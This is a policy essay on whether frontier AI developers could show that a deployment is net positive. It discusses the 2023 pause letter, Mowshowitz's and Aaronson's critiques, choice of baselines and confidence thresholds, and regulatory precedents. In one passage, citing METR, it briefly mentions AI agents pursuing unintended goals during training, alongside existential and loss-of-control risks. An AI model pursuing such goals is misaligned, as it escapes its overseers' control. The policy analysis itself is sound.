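# Can AI developers be required to show that a deployment will be net positive?

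## The standard and the objection to it

A net-benefit standard allows a technology to go ahead only if someone has shown, with stated confidence, that its total benefits exceed its total harms, relative to a baseline of what would happen without the release. In the version considered here, the developer has the burden of proof, so it must produce the evidence and may not release the technology if that evidence is insufficient.

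People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the developer of a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, could ever show that deploying it will be net positive. Much of the doubt comes from the breadth of the technology. Electricity and the internet are general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy for purposes that no inventor chose. Both were also transformative, changing how whole societies live and work. If AI is similar, its effects will depend on millions of decisions that its developer does not make.

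### The letter of March 2023

The dispute goes back to an open letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a think tank that works to prevent large-scale harm from powerful technologies, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The request covered only training. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it was not asking anyone to withdraw systems already on the market. By 5 May, a mixed group of 27,565 people had signed. The laboratories kept training, and at the end of that month, in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk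 and Next Steps* (2023), the institute reported seeing no sign of even a slowdown.

The letter opens its case by asking whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, whether we should build nonhuman minds that might replace us, and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. Propaganda and lost jobs are familiar social harms, though on a new scale. Replacement and loss of control are existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future.

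The disputed sentence comes just after these questions. The institute wrote that laboratories should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and that the risks "will be manageable". This is a net-benefit standard because the first condition concerns the overall balance of good and bad effects, while the second concerns only harm.

In the next sentence, the institute added that this confidence must be well justified and must increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects. Those effects include good ones, so a system that might cure diseases and double incomes would require more confidence than one that sorts photographs, even before anyone had named a serious harm from it. This makes some sense, since a mistake about a powerful system does more harm. But the systems with the largest effects also tend to be the ones whose effects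 are hardest to predict, so developers would likely struggle most to reach the required confidence for those systems.

Further on, the institute separately demanded that laboratories and outside experts spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, so that any system following them is "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This tests only safety, so a developer could pass with a useless product. The phrase comes from criminal law, where it sets how sure a court must be to convict. In a note to the phrase, the institute claimed ample legal precedent and cited the AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, under which AI systems must not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That standard is much weaker, because a system can meet it even when everyone agrees that it poses a risk, as long as the risk is reasonable.

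The institute's detailed proposals were more modest still. Its brief *Policymaking in the Pause* (April 2023) repeated the words about reasonable doubt in the introduction, then recommended that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a risk assessment, and that accredited auditors certify the more powerful general-purpose systems before deployment. To earn the certificate, a developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against risk and disclose any remaining risks "deemed tolerable". These rules would not require a developer to show that benefits exceed harms. Because the institute never turned its sentence about positive effects into a regulation, an objection to that sentence has only limited force against the programme.

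### Mowshowitz's objection

Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023) collected the arguments for and against signing the letter. The objections he considered reasonable included one that he had not seen anyone else make explicitly. It contains two claims, one about feasibility and one about candour.

The feasibility claim is that requiring confidence that a deployment would be net positive is "completely unreasonable", because such a standard "can never be and would never be met" for a new technology with wide effects on society. The candour claim is that people who think training GPT-5 poses an existential threat, and that nobody should ever do it, should argue for that directly: "don't hide behind proving it won't take our jobs, actually make that case".

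Either claim can be true without the other. If a regulator found a workable way to estimate net benefit, the feasibility claim would be false, but a campaigner who feared extinction should still tell the public the real reason. If nobody could ever produce the estimate, supporters of the standard would not necessarily be hiding anything. Some of them care about jobs and propaganda for their own sake, and others may sincerely believe that whoever changes everyone's life should first show that the change is for the better. The feasibility claim alone also doesn't prove the standard wrong, because a test that no one can pass is attractive to a person who wants a halt. Mowshowitz argues that such a person should instead write "should not be developed" and defend those words.

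He states the feasibility claim at different strengths. In the passage above he writes "never", but elsewhere in the post he says that the standard seems hard to meet, that it is "not so far from a de facto ban", or that it might be effectively impossible to meet. A single technology that met the standard in advance would refute the strong version, but not the milder claim that regulators who applied the standard would approve almost nothing in practice. He gives little support for either version. He points to American regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and asserts that the burden here would be larger still, but he does not try to estimate it.

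Mowshowitz proposed two sentences to replace the institute's. Under the first, laboratories should develop a powerful system only once "we are certain that the new system can be contained" and that it poses no existential risk to humanity. Under the second, they should not deploy it without robust risk assessments that the public can read. Neither requires the system to be beneficial, so a developer would no longer have to forecast employment or the health of public debate before training, and could go ahead with a system that was unlikely to do any good.

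Read literally, though, the new test may be no easier to pass than the old one, because "certain" is a stronger word than "confident". He relaxes it later in the post, where he asks for "acceptably little" existential risk and for highly robust checks instead of mathematical proof. In that form the test is close to a catastrophic-risk standard, which requires only that the chance of specified extreme harms be acceptably low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for example, defines catastrophic risk as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people, a category that includes existential risk. A developer might try to show that it meets such a standard with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

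Even so, Mowshowitz was glad that the letter existed and wrote that he would be thrilled if the pause happened, though he did not expect it to. He thought six months would hardly slow progress, because laboratories could go on gathering data, refining their techniques and building products around GPT-4. He valued the pause as a way to practise coordination before anyone urgently needed it. He thought the next generation of models was unlikely to threaten human survival. He regretted that the institute had conflated dangers that call for very different remedies, and added that a proposal mainly about protecting jobs would have been terrible.

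### Aaronson's four questions

The same week, Scott Aaronson put four questions to the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* (2023). Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, was then spending a year at OpenAI working on the foundations of AI safety, but he spoke only for himself. He also described how he thought a follower of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a complete shutdown, would answer. Mowshowitz replied to the questions in his own post.

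| Aaronson's question | The answer he credits to Yudkowsky's position | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would the same rationale have applied to the printing press, radio, aeroplanes or the internet? | No. AI could become to us as we are to orangutans. | A firm no where the worry is existential; "kind of, yeah" for other parts of the letter. |
| Why six months, and not six weeks or six years? | Six months is far too short but better than no pause. | Six weeks would achieve nothing, and nobody would agree to six years. |
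| When would we know that it was safe to resume? | When we can explain mathematically why the systems will do nothing bad. | When robust checks show acceptably little existential risk. |
| Did you ridicule GPT as unimpressive until last week, and if so, how can it now be dangerous? | GPT-4 is extremely impressive, which is why it is terrifying. | GPT-4 is impressive, and the worry is about later advances. |

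The printing press is a concrete case for the feasibility claim. Aaronson wrote that he would be less confused by signatories who openly argued that the world should have paused improvements to the press to avert Europe's religious wars, and radio to prevent the rise of Hitler, and that it should have trusted governments to manage those pauses. Few people would argue this, and a signatory who won't has to name a relevant difference between AI and the press. The risk of extinction or loss of control is such a difference, but propaganda isn't, because printers also produced plenty of it. A signatory worried about work could answer that the press never threatened to automate all jobs. This may be right, but the argument then depends on how much AI will affect employment, which is one of the things a developer would have to estimate.

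His question about when to resume has two possible answers. Further scaling, meaning the training of larger and more capable models, could resume once we know it is safe, or once the risks of pausing exceed the risks of scaling. The second condition is easier to meet because delay has downsides of its own. If supporters of a pause accept only the first condition, and nobody can ever establish that scaling is safe, then the precautionary principle (roughly, that one should hold back from an action whose dangers one cannot rule out) applies forever. A six-month pause then becomes permanent without anyone having to argue for that.

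In extracts from his *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky calls for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs and suggests that making superhuman AI safe could take thirty years or more. He says he is not asking for perfect safety, only for safety in the sense of "not killing literally everyone", which is a less demanding standard than Aaronson's summary of the position implies. This is a direct existential-risk case, meaning an argument that nobody should build or release a system because it might cause an existential catastrophe, whatever its other effects. Mowshowitz cited it as an example of the candour he wanted.

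Aaronson agreed that the position was consistent but was not persuaded by it. He thought the story leading from a GPT-5 training run to everyone's death had too many gaps, and he could just as easily imagine GPT-5 saving the world from various kinds of human stupidity. He wrote that one actual major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause. So a campaigner can fully satisfy the candour claim and still have to persuade people that the position is right.

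### Development and deployment

The institute wrote about when laboratories should develop a system, while Mowshowitz's objection, in its best-known wording, is about confidence in a deployment. OpenAI defines development as the activities that enhance a technology, which for a frontier model chiefly means training, and deployment as the ways of releasing it for external impact. Mowshowitz knew what the institute had written, and elsewhere in his post he treats the standard as a test for development. Still, whether the standard applies to development or deployment changes what a developer would have to prove and what evidence it could have.

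Before training, there is no model to examine, so the developer would have to forecast what the system will be able to do and what society will do with it. Once the model is finished, outsiders can test it before deployment. The developer can also release it in stages to growing groups of users, learn from what happens, and stop or withdraw it at any step. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which the institute quoted in its letter, relies heavily on this kind of learning. OpenAI argued that planning in a vacuum was very difficult because most expert predictions in the field had been wrong so far, and that society would do better to adjust to a series of gradually stronger systems. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But if the conclusion is even partly right, much of the evidence for net benefit comes from deployment, and a rule that requires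 the evidence before development forbids the main way of getting it. On this point, the institute's wording is more vulnerable to the feasibility claim than the version Mowshowitz attacked.

The dangers also differ between development and deployment. A model that never leaves the laboratory will not flood the internet with propaganda or replace many workers, but it may still be dangerous. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, lists theft of the model, misuse by the laboratory's own staff, and AI agents that pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. It adds that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can end misuse by customers by taking a model off its public service, but the trained model still exists and someone can still steal it. A test just before deployment may therefore come too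 late for existential risk, though it is the natural point to assess effects on jobs. Mowshowitz's substitute wording follows this division, placing containment and existential risk before development and the public assessment before deployment.

Companies had made the same distinction between training and deployment in practice. OpenAI wanted independent audits before releases and thought that review before training might become important "at some point"; the institute replied in its letter that the point had come. Later in 2023, OpenAI told the UK AI Safety Summit that its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft approved decisions to deploy models above a certain capability, but did not review decisions to train them. GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed.

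Deployment also happens in stages. Mowshowitz pointed out that the Alignment Research Center, which examined GPT-4 for signs of existential danger before release, had worked with a less capable version than the one the public received. Less than two weeks after the release, OpenAI added plug-ins that let the model use other services. Evidence that the model was net positive when first released would not have been enough to show that it was net positive with plug-ins.

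## Deciding what has to be shown

The institute's sentence about positive effects leaves open whether GPT-4 with plug-ins counts as the same product as GPT-4 alone. It also leaves open what to compare the release with, whose gains and losses to count, over what period, and how much confidence is enough. Each of these five questions has more than one defensible answer, and the same model can pass or fail on the same evidence depending on which answers are used. A developer that is free to choose the answers will tend to choose ones that favour release.

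### The unit

A regulator could ask for a verdict on a model, one release of it, a single use, or a whole class of technology. Judging the model makes sense if the worry is what a system can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets capability thresholds and has the company test each new model against them before deployment.

The public, though, receives a model together with its safeguards, tools and terms of access, which is a reason to judge the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which covers models that anyone can download, recommends retesting the affected components whenever a developer materially changes the training methods, the tools or the mode of release. Under a similar rule for net benefit, plug-ins would have needed a new assessment. But a single update rarely has a detectable effect on employment or public debate, so a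 developer could exploit the rule by releasing a large change in small steps and truthfully reporting no measurable harm from any of them.

Single uses are the easiest to assess. A hospital, for example, can run a trial to see whether its doctors find more tumours with a model's help. But the same model can also write fake reviews, so an assessment of the medical use applies to the whole release only if the developer can restrict customers to that use.

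Only an assessment of the whole class captures effects that many models produce together, such as a fall in wages. But it can also approve harmful members of the class because others are beneficial. *Technological Impact Assessment* (Clarke, 2025) uses electricity generation to show how much depends on the level of detail. An analyst can study carbon-based sources together or look separately at brown coal and gas, which each have their own consequences. A favourable verdict on electricity generation in general would approve brown coal because of the benefits of hydropower. Likewise, a favourable verdict on AI in general might approve a chatbot that isolates its users because of the benefits of drug discovery. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that a single risk analysis might cover a broad category of models, which would avoid a new analysis for each release. This would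 also save work under a net-benefit standard, but someone other than the developer would need to define the category.

### The baseline

The simplest baseline is a world in which nobody releases anything similar. Most people probably have this in mind when they ask whether a technology is good for society. But if a rival has already released a comparable model, one company cannot restore that world by withholding its own.

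The choice of baseline can change the result greatly, as an example with assumed numbers shows. Suppose that a new model brings 100 units of benefit and 80 of harm compared with having no such models, while a rival's model already on the market brings 95 and 79. Suppose also that releasing both brings no more benefit or harm than releasing the new model alone. The new model then scores +20 against no release but only +4 against the rival's release, because it adds 5 units of benefit and 1 of harm. Both figures are accurate, but a developer that measured benefits against no release and harms against the rival's model would report +99, so a regulator should insist on the same baseline for both.

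*International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the dangers of releasing models openly should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that from closed models and other technologies. This keeps restrictions in proportion, since banning what everyone can already get achieves little. The same report warns of a "boiling frog" problem: unless someone first sets a tolerable level of risk, many small increases can add up to a danger that nobody would have accepted at once. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise warns that total risk could grow exponentially if each new model only has to match the existing ones.

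OpenAI's framework avoids this by fixing the baseline's date. For biological and chemical weapons, it measures how much a model helps a novice compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot change the baseline. But each year the comparison measures more of what AI as a whole has changed and less of what one more release would change.

Under the same framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause the day after the framework appeared.

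Anthropic moved further in this direction in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry, arguing that if a careful developer pauses, the least careful ones set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the company no longer commits to withholding potentially unsafe models once someone else has released one. Anthropic also writes that it aims for its models to do the world more good than harm, and that it will explain in periodic Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It has therefore voluntarily adopted something close to a net-benefit standard, though it decides for itself whether its models meet that standard.

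The argument from rivals is sound for a single company that cannot influence the others, but it fails as a rule for all of them. If five companies have similar models, each can show that its own release adds almost nothing to the harm the other four are doing, and all five pass even when the releases together leave everyone worse off. Reporting a model's absolute risk alongside its marginal risk would partly remedy this. Mowshowitz considers it a key aim of the Risk Reports to disclose the absolute risk even when the marginal risk is small.

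A third possible baseline is a later release, which is often the most realistic one because developers seldom have to choose between releasing now and never releasing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the choice between releasing now and later as a game between defenders and attackers. A public release gives both sides the newest model, whereas a pre-release gives it to the defenders first and leaves the attackers one generation behind. For each step from one model to the next, the researchers drew 150 sets of values for the uncertain quantities and recorded how often a pre-release was the better strategy. In the model, welfare depends on the gap in capability between the two sides, and strengthening both equally intensifies attacks without making defenders better off. An immediate release can therefore be better than no release but worse than waiting a few months, and a developer that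 compares it only with no release doesn't have to address that possibility. This is true even before counting what the developer might learn during the delay.

### An experiment in which the baseline reverses the sign

In all these examples the baseline changes the size of the net benefit, but it can also determine whether there is one. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues showed this for TikTok and Instagram in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) by asking students to value the same platforms against two alternatives.

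Bursztyn and colleagues recruited students through a company that runs online panels at American colleges. They asked about TikTok in July 2023 and about Instagram over the next two months. The main samples had 371 users and 336 non-users of TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users of Instagram. Another 272 students answered the same questions about navigation apps such as Google Maps.

The researchers first asked students how much they would need to be paid to switch off their own account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. To encourage honest answers, they explained that a computer would generate an offer, and that a student chosen for the study would receive it only if it exceeded the amount they had asked for. A student who asked for too much could therefore miss a deal worth taking. On average, students asked for $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. By the usual method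 of valuing a free product, both platforms make their users considerably better off.

Next, the students had to imagine that the researchers had also offered to pay all the other participating students at their university to leave. The amounts fell to $39 and $37, which makes sense because a platform is worth less when fewer friends use it.

Finally, the researchers asked students about switching off the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. The average user no longer needed compensation and would have paid $24 for this to happen on TikTok and $6 on Instagram. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay something.

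The two valuations are consistent. Let u(1, X) be the value of using a platform when a fraction X of other people use it, and u(0, X) the value of staying off it. The first question measures u(1, X) − u(0, X), the gain from being on the platform when others are. The final question measures u(1, X) − u(0, 0), the gain compared with a world in which nobody is on it. Subtracting the first answer from the final one gives u(0, X) − u(0, 0), the effect of other people's use on someone who stays off. For the average TikTok user, this is −24 − 55, a loss of $79. Bursztyn and colleagues call the result a product market trap, in which people use the product because being left out is worse, but would still prefer that it did not exist.

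The mass deactivation was to go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and respondents in the Instagram survey put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations, so doubt about the plan does not explain the result. Selection casts more doubt on the figures. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users who started the survey agreed to take part, and Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the value to the wider population uncertain. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused said they would prefer a world without the platform, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The Instagram result is also much weaker than the TikTok result. Navigation apps kept a large positive value even in the final question, which suggests that the method does not make every product look like a trap.

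Researchers have begun to run the individual version of this test on AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), whose title states its main finding, recruited 625 people and offered those in the treatment group an $80 bonus for giving up AI. The study compares people who stop using AI with people who continue, in a society where AI remains available, so it cannot show what life would be like if nobody had it. A student may need AI to keep up with classmates who use it, and an applicant may need it because the other applicants use it to polish their letters. To measure the effect of everyone going without AI, researchers would have to withdraw it from whole schools or towns and compare them with others that kept it.

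### Whose gains and losses, and for how long

The social-media experiment also shows that a company surveying only its customers can miss the people who dislike its product most. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that the average payment to remove TikTok from campus rose from $24 to $43 when non-users were included. For Instagram, it rose from $6 to $9.

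Clarke calls such people, who are affected by a system but take no part in it, "usees". He finds that organisations sponsoring an assessment commonly consider only parties powerful enough to affect the project's success. For a frontier model, the usees would include translators who lose commissions and people whose voices fraudsters imitate. Because the letter was about society, its standard has to include people who never chose the product, although counting only customers has the advantage that their purchases provide evidence of what they value.

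Even if everyone is counted, there is still the question of how to add up their gains and losses. The total can be positive while millions of people lose their livelihoods, if others gain more. Some would accept this, especially if the winners compensated the losers. Others would require that no large group end up worse off, which is far harder to show. Money is a convenient common scale, but a rich person can offer more than a poor one for the same improvement in their life. A developer could exploit this by using willingness to pay as the only measure of gains and losses.

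The assessment period matters because gains and losses arrive at different times. If workers lose their jobs in the first two years and new industries appear in the following ten, a deployment fails over a short period but may pass over a long one. If people slowly lose skills that they have handed over to machines, it may pass over a short period and fail over a long one. Someone can check a short-term forecast, whereas a longer one includes more of what people care about but depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, a harm fifty years away counts for about 23% of its size, and at 7% for about 3%.

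A developer could also define the assessment so that it excludes slow harms. OpenAI's framework tracks only risks that it can find a way to measure and whose severe harms would be immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are reasonable in a policy about catastrophes, where they keep a long list of vague worries from crowding out a few grave ones. But a net-benefit estimate that used them would leave out most of the social effects that the letter mentions.

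### Positive in expectation and confidently positive

Suppose the developer has settled all of this and has an estimate of the net effect, with a range of uncertainty. To show that the release is positive in expectation, the developer only has to show that the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, is above zero, whereas a requirement of confidence depends on how likely the actual outcome is to be above zero.

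If a deployment's net effect follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance that it is positive depends only on the ratio μ/σ and equals Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A deployment with a ratio of 0.5 has a positive expected effect but only a 69% chance of being net positive. A ratio of 1 raises that chance to 84%, and a 95% chance requires a ratio of at least 1.645.

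Expected value is a sensible guide for someone who makes many small, independent bets, because the good and bad results average out. A society that adopts a transformative technology makes the bet only once, which is the best argument for also requiring confidence that the technology will do good. But a rule that requires 95% confidence blocks technologies that would very probably do good, such as one with an 84% chance.

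Under the letter's proposal, the required confidence increases with the magnitude of the effects. In this model, multiplying every effect by ten multiplies both μ and σ by ten, so their ratio stays the same. Two technologies with a ratio of 2 therefore each have a 97.7% chance of being net positive, even if every good and bad effect of one is ten times larger. If the rule requires 95% for small technologies and 99% for large ones, the small one passes and the large one fails, although the balance of good and harm is identical. A supporter of the rule can reply that society might recover from the smaller failure but not from the larger one. This is a serious reply, but it is about whether recovery is possible, and a rule could refer to that directly without penalising size.

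A release can also pass a 95% confidence test and still have a negative expected value. For example, a release with a 99% chance of gaining 1 unit and a 1% chance of losing 200 passes, but its expected value is −1.01. This cannot happen if the effect is normally distributed, because any release that passes then has a positive mean. When there is a small chance of catastrophe, however, a developer could show 95% confidence in a positive effect while showing very little about the risk of extinction.

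The standard deviation is also the easiest number to understate. Suppose that the well-understood effects of a model have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives 97.7% confidence that their total is positive. If we include the model's effect on public debate, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, independent of the rest, confidence falls to about 81%. A developer that left out public debate because nobody could measure it would pass, and the omission might be mistaken for rigour.

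### Why more benefits may not bring more confidence

The overall effect of a technology with many uses may be easier to predict than any single effect, because errors in the individual predictions could cancel out. An insurer can similarly predict its total claims without knowing whose house will burn down. The more the effects share the same causes, the less their errors will cancel.

The following illustration uses assumed numbers. A technology has k separate effects of equal size, each with mean m and standard deviation s, and each with a ratio m/s of 0.5, so that every one of them is more likely good than bad. Any two effects have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of zero means that learning how one effect turned out gives no hint about another, and a correlation of one means that they rise and fall together. The total then has a mean of km and a variance, the square of its standard deviation,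 of ks²(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Dividing the mean by the standard deviation gives the overall ratio:

0.5√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table gives the resulting chance that the total effect is positive.

| Number of effects | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 84% | 82% | 78% |
| 11 | 95% | 91% | 81% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 98% | 84% |
| No limit | approaches 100% | approaches 99% | approaches 84% |

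If each effect has a ratio of 0.5 and the effects are uncorrelated, 11 effects are enough to reach 95% confidence, so adding more benefits helps the developer. With a correlation of 0.05, it takes 23. With a correlation of 0.25, the combined ratio cannot exceed 0.5/√0.25 = 1, which limits confidence to about 84% however many benefits the developer adds. Any correlation above roughly 0.09 makes 95% impossible to reach.

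The standard is therefore unreachable in this example because of shared uncertainty, not breadth alone. The effects of frontier AI plausibly share a good deal of uncertainty too. How well governments adapt could affect employment, public debate and security all at once, and so could the number of companies that end up controlling the best models. Even a thousand studies of separate uses would not resolve these uncertainties.

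Two things could make it easier for the developer to reach 95%. Some effects offset each other. If AI raises output faster than expected, for example, it may also displace more workers, so a good surprise partly cancels a bad one. Better evidence could also raise the ratio for each effect. At a correlation of 0.25, a ratio of about 0.83 would be enough to reach 95%, given enough effects. But the example assumes that every effect is good on average, which favors the developer. And a developer that treated its eleven effects as independent when their correlation was 0.25 would report 95% confidence when 81% was justified, even if its estimate of each effect stayed the same.

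## Where proof of benefit is already required

Mowshowitz thought no new technology with wide effects on society could ever meet a net-benefit standard. Regulators in other fields already apply similar standards to narrower cases. American drug companies have to show that a medicine works before they can sell it. Britain bans new uses of radiation until a minister finds they do more good than harm, and the EU lets companies keep using some dangerous chemicals if they can show that the benefits outweigh the risks. Applicants regularly pass these three tests. Norway applies a broader test, whether a genetically modified organism will benefit society, and has approved almost nothing in 33 years, though few companies have applied.

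### Medicines

From 1938, American law required companies to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required them to show that it was effective. The company must supply "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that the drug does what its label claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't have to prove that a drug doesn't work. If the studies are inconclusive, the company may not sell the drug.

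*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how the FDA reviews a new drug. A company tests a molecule on animals, then on people without the disease for basic toxicity (phase I), and then on patients for safety and efficacy (phases II and III). The FDA can follow the trials as they happen, and it bases its decision on a massive dossier that the company submits at the end. It can later change the label, order further studies or take the drug off the market.

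By common industry estimates, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, while the FDA approves most of those that reach a full application. The approval rate is therefore a poor measure of how hard the test is, because companies have already dropped most of the drugs that would fail it. Requiring proof only of safety lets many more drugs through. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that had reached the market between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, it found roughly 1,000 of them ineffective.

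The test for drugs is still much narrower than a net-benefit standard. The FDA weighs a drug's effect on a disease against its side effects, and nobody has to show that society will be better off. When the agency approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, it did not have to consider what the pill would do to marriage or to women's careers. The evidence gathered after approval is also patchy. Moore and Furberg, cited by Carpenter and Ezell, studied the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 and found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to study them further.

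### Radiation and the Rolls-Royce reactor

Radiation protection comes closer to a net-benefit standard. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations most countries follow, has a principle of justification, which holds that any decision to expose people to a new source of radiation should do more good than harm. *The Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation Regulations 2004* make this principle law in Britain. A new class of practice is justified if its benefit to individuals or society outweighs the damage to health it may cause, and nobody may carry it out until a minister has decided that it is justified. The minister can demand information from people other than the applicant and can decide without an application, so the applicant does not have to gather all the evidence. But the practice remains banned as long as the evidence is insufficient.

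Applications are rare. The government's *Justification of Practices Involving Ionising Radiation application register* (2013) gained only four applications in 2024 and 2025: two for reactors, one for a fusion machine, and one for X-raying lorry cabs at ports with the driver inside. There are too few cases for a success rate to mean much.

One of the reactors was the Rolls-Royce SMR, a small design whose standard parts could be built in factories. Defra, the British environment ministry, described justification to the public as a high-level assessment of whether the practice "gives an overall benefit to society". On 13 March 2026, Defra (2026) announced that the reactor had passed this assessment.

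In Defra's *The Secretary of State's decision as Justifying Authority on the Regulatory Justification*, the minister counted low-carbon electricity, security of supply and jobs as benefits. The application cited a United Nations study that put nuclear power's emissions at 5.1 to 6.4 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour over its life cycle. The main harms were radiation, waste and the small chance of a serious accident, which could cost tens of billions of pounds. Defra expected the most exposed members of the public to receive less than 0.3 millisieverts a year from the reactor, compared with the 2.6 that the average person in Britain already receives, mostly from natural sources.

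Defra did not add up these effects or say how confident it was in the result. It conceded that nobody could yet determine the exact cost of the electricity or fully quantify the radiological impact of an accident. It left fuel efficiency, local effects and the safety of particular sites for regulators to assess later. Even so, it found the balance so clear that it dropped a second public consultation it had expected to hold.

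Defra could be this sure partly because the reactor resembles earlier ones. It is a pressurised water reactor, a type that operators have run for thousands of reactor-years, and Defra could compare its expected discharges with those of Sizewell B, a plant already in service. Defra could also count low-carbon electricity as a benefit without predicting what customers would do with it, whereas much of the uncertainty about an AI model concerns how people will use it.

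The test may also have been lenient. The regulations require the deciding minister to be functionally separate from anyone promoting the practice, so the environment ministry handles reactors rather than the energy ministry. But the same government had awarded the design a grant of up to £210 million, and a state company had chosen it for Britain's first small reactors. Burges Salmon, a law firm, reported that a review of nuclear regulation had recommended accepting planning permission, a site licence or an intermediate stage of the design assessment as sufficient proof of justification. Under that proposal, a developer could pass the benefit test without anyone separately weighing the benefits.

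Parliament also has to approve each decision. The regulations for the Rolls-Royce reactor reached a House of Lords committee on 7 July, according to *Justification Decision (Generation of Power by the RR SMR) Regulations 2026* (2026) in Hansard, the official record of debates.

### Hazardous chemicals

REACH, the EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, includes an explicit test of benefits against risks. Once the EU has placed a substance of very high concern, such as a carcinogen, on its authorisation list and a set date has passed, a company may use it only with the European Commission's permission. A company that cannot show that it adequately controls the risk may still get permission if it shows both that the socio-economic benefits of the use outweigh the risks to health and the environment and that no suitable alternative exists.

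The applicant usually describes what would happen if the Commission refused. For example, a factory might close or move abroad, and profits and jobs would be lost. The applicant then compares that loss with the expected cases of illness, often after putting a monetary value on the illnesses. Two expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency check the figures. The Commission has granted the great majority of applications. Approval normally lasts a limited number of years, after which the company has to make its case again.

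This high success rate should give AI developers little encouragement. Most companies that apply already use the substance, so they can estimate its benefit from what it would cost to stop. A company with a new technology has no existing use to base an estimate on. Companies that can easily switch to something safer also have little reason to apply.

Broader applications are harder to defend. In April 2023, the EU's Court of Justice annulled much of an authorisation for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that companies use in metal plating. The authorisation covered loosely described uses at many sites, and the court found that the Commission had granted it without enough information about the risk to health.

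### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Of the laws covered here, Norway's Gene Technology Act of 1993 comes closest to the institute's sentence. Haugen explains in *Genetic Technology and Food Security* that a genetically modified organism (GMO) must not harm health or the environment, and that its release must also benefit society, be ethically justifiable and socially acceptable, and be likely to promote sustainable development. In practice, officials treat benefit, ethics and sustainability as three separate criteria and can refuse an application that fails any one of them. Applicants must answer a list of questions about each.

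Norway's biotechnology advisory board, Bioteknologirådet, reviewed the results in *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026). The only GMOs the country has approved for sale under the act in 33 years are six varieties of cut carnation. No one has yet completed a field trial of a GMO there. This looks like the outcome Mowshowitz predicted.

But the three criteria have decided only one case. Norway banned an EU-approved maize called 1507 from use in animal feed and industry. It objected on ethical grounds, partly because farmers who grow the maize abroad use a weedkiller that Norway prohibits. It did not claim that the maize was dangerous.

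Most of the gap between Norway and the EU has causes other than the benefit test. Norway receives almost no applications, and many GMO products never face the test. Processed goods such as oil and meal contain nothing living, so they fall under ordinary food law, which has no social benefit requirement. The EU had approved 89 GMO products for food and feed by February 2026. Norway had approved one processed product, an oil from modified rapeseed for feeding farmed fish, and as far as Bioteknologirådet knows, no feed producer has used it. The benefit test cannot explain why companies have not applied to sell other oils and meals. More likely reasons are a small market, wary buyers and the need for a separate national application. EU farmers grow only one modified crop even though the EU has no benefit test, but the EU's own rules are strict enough to account for much of that.

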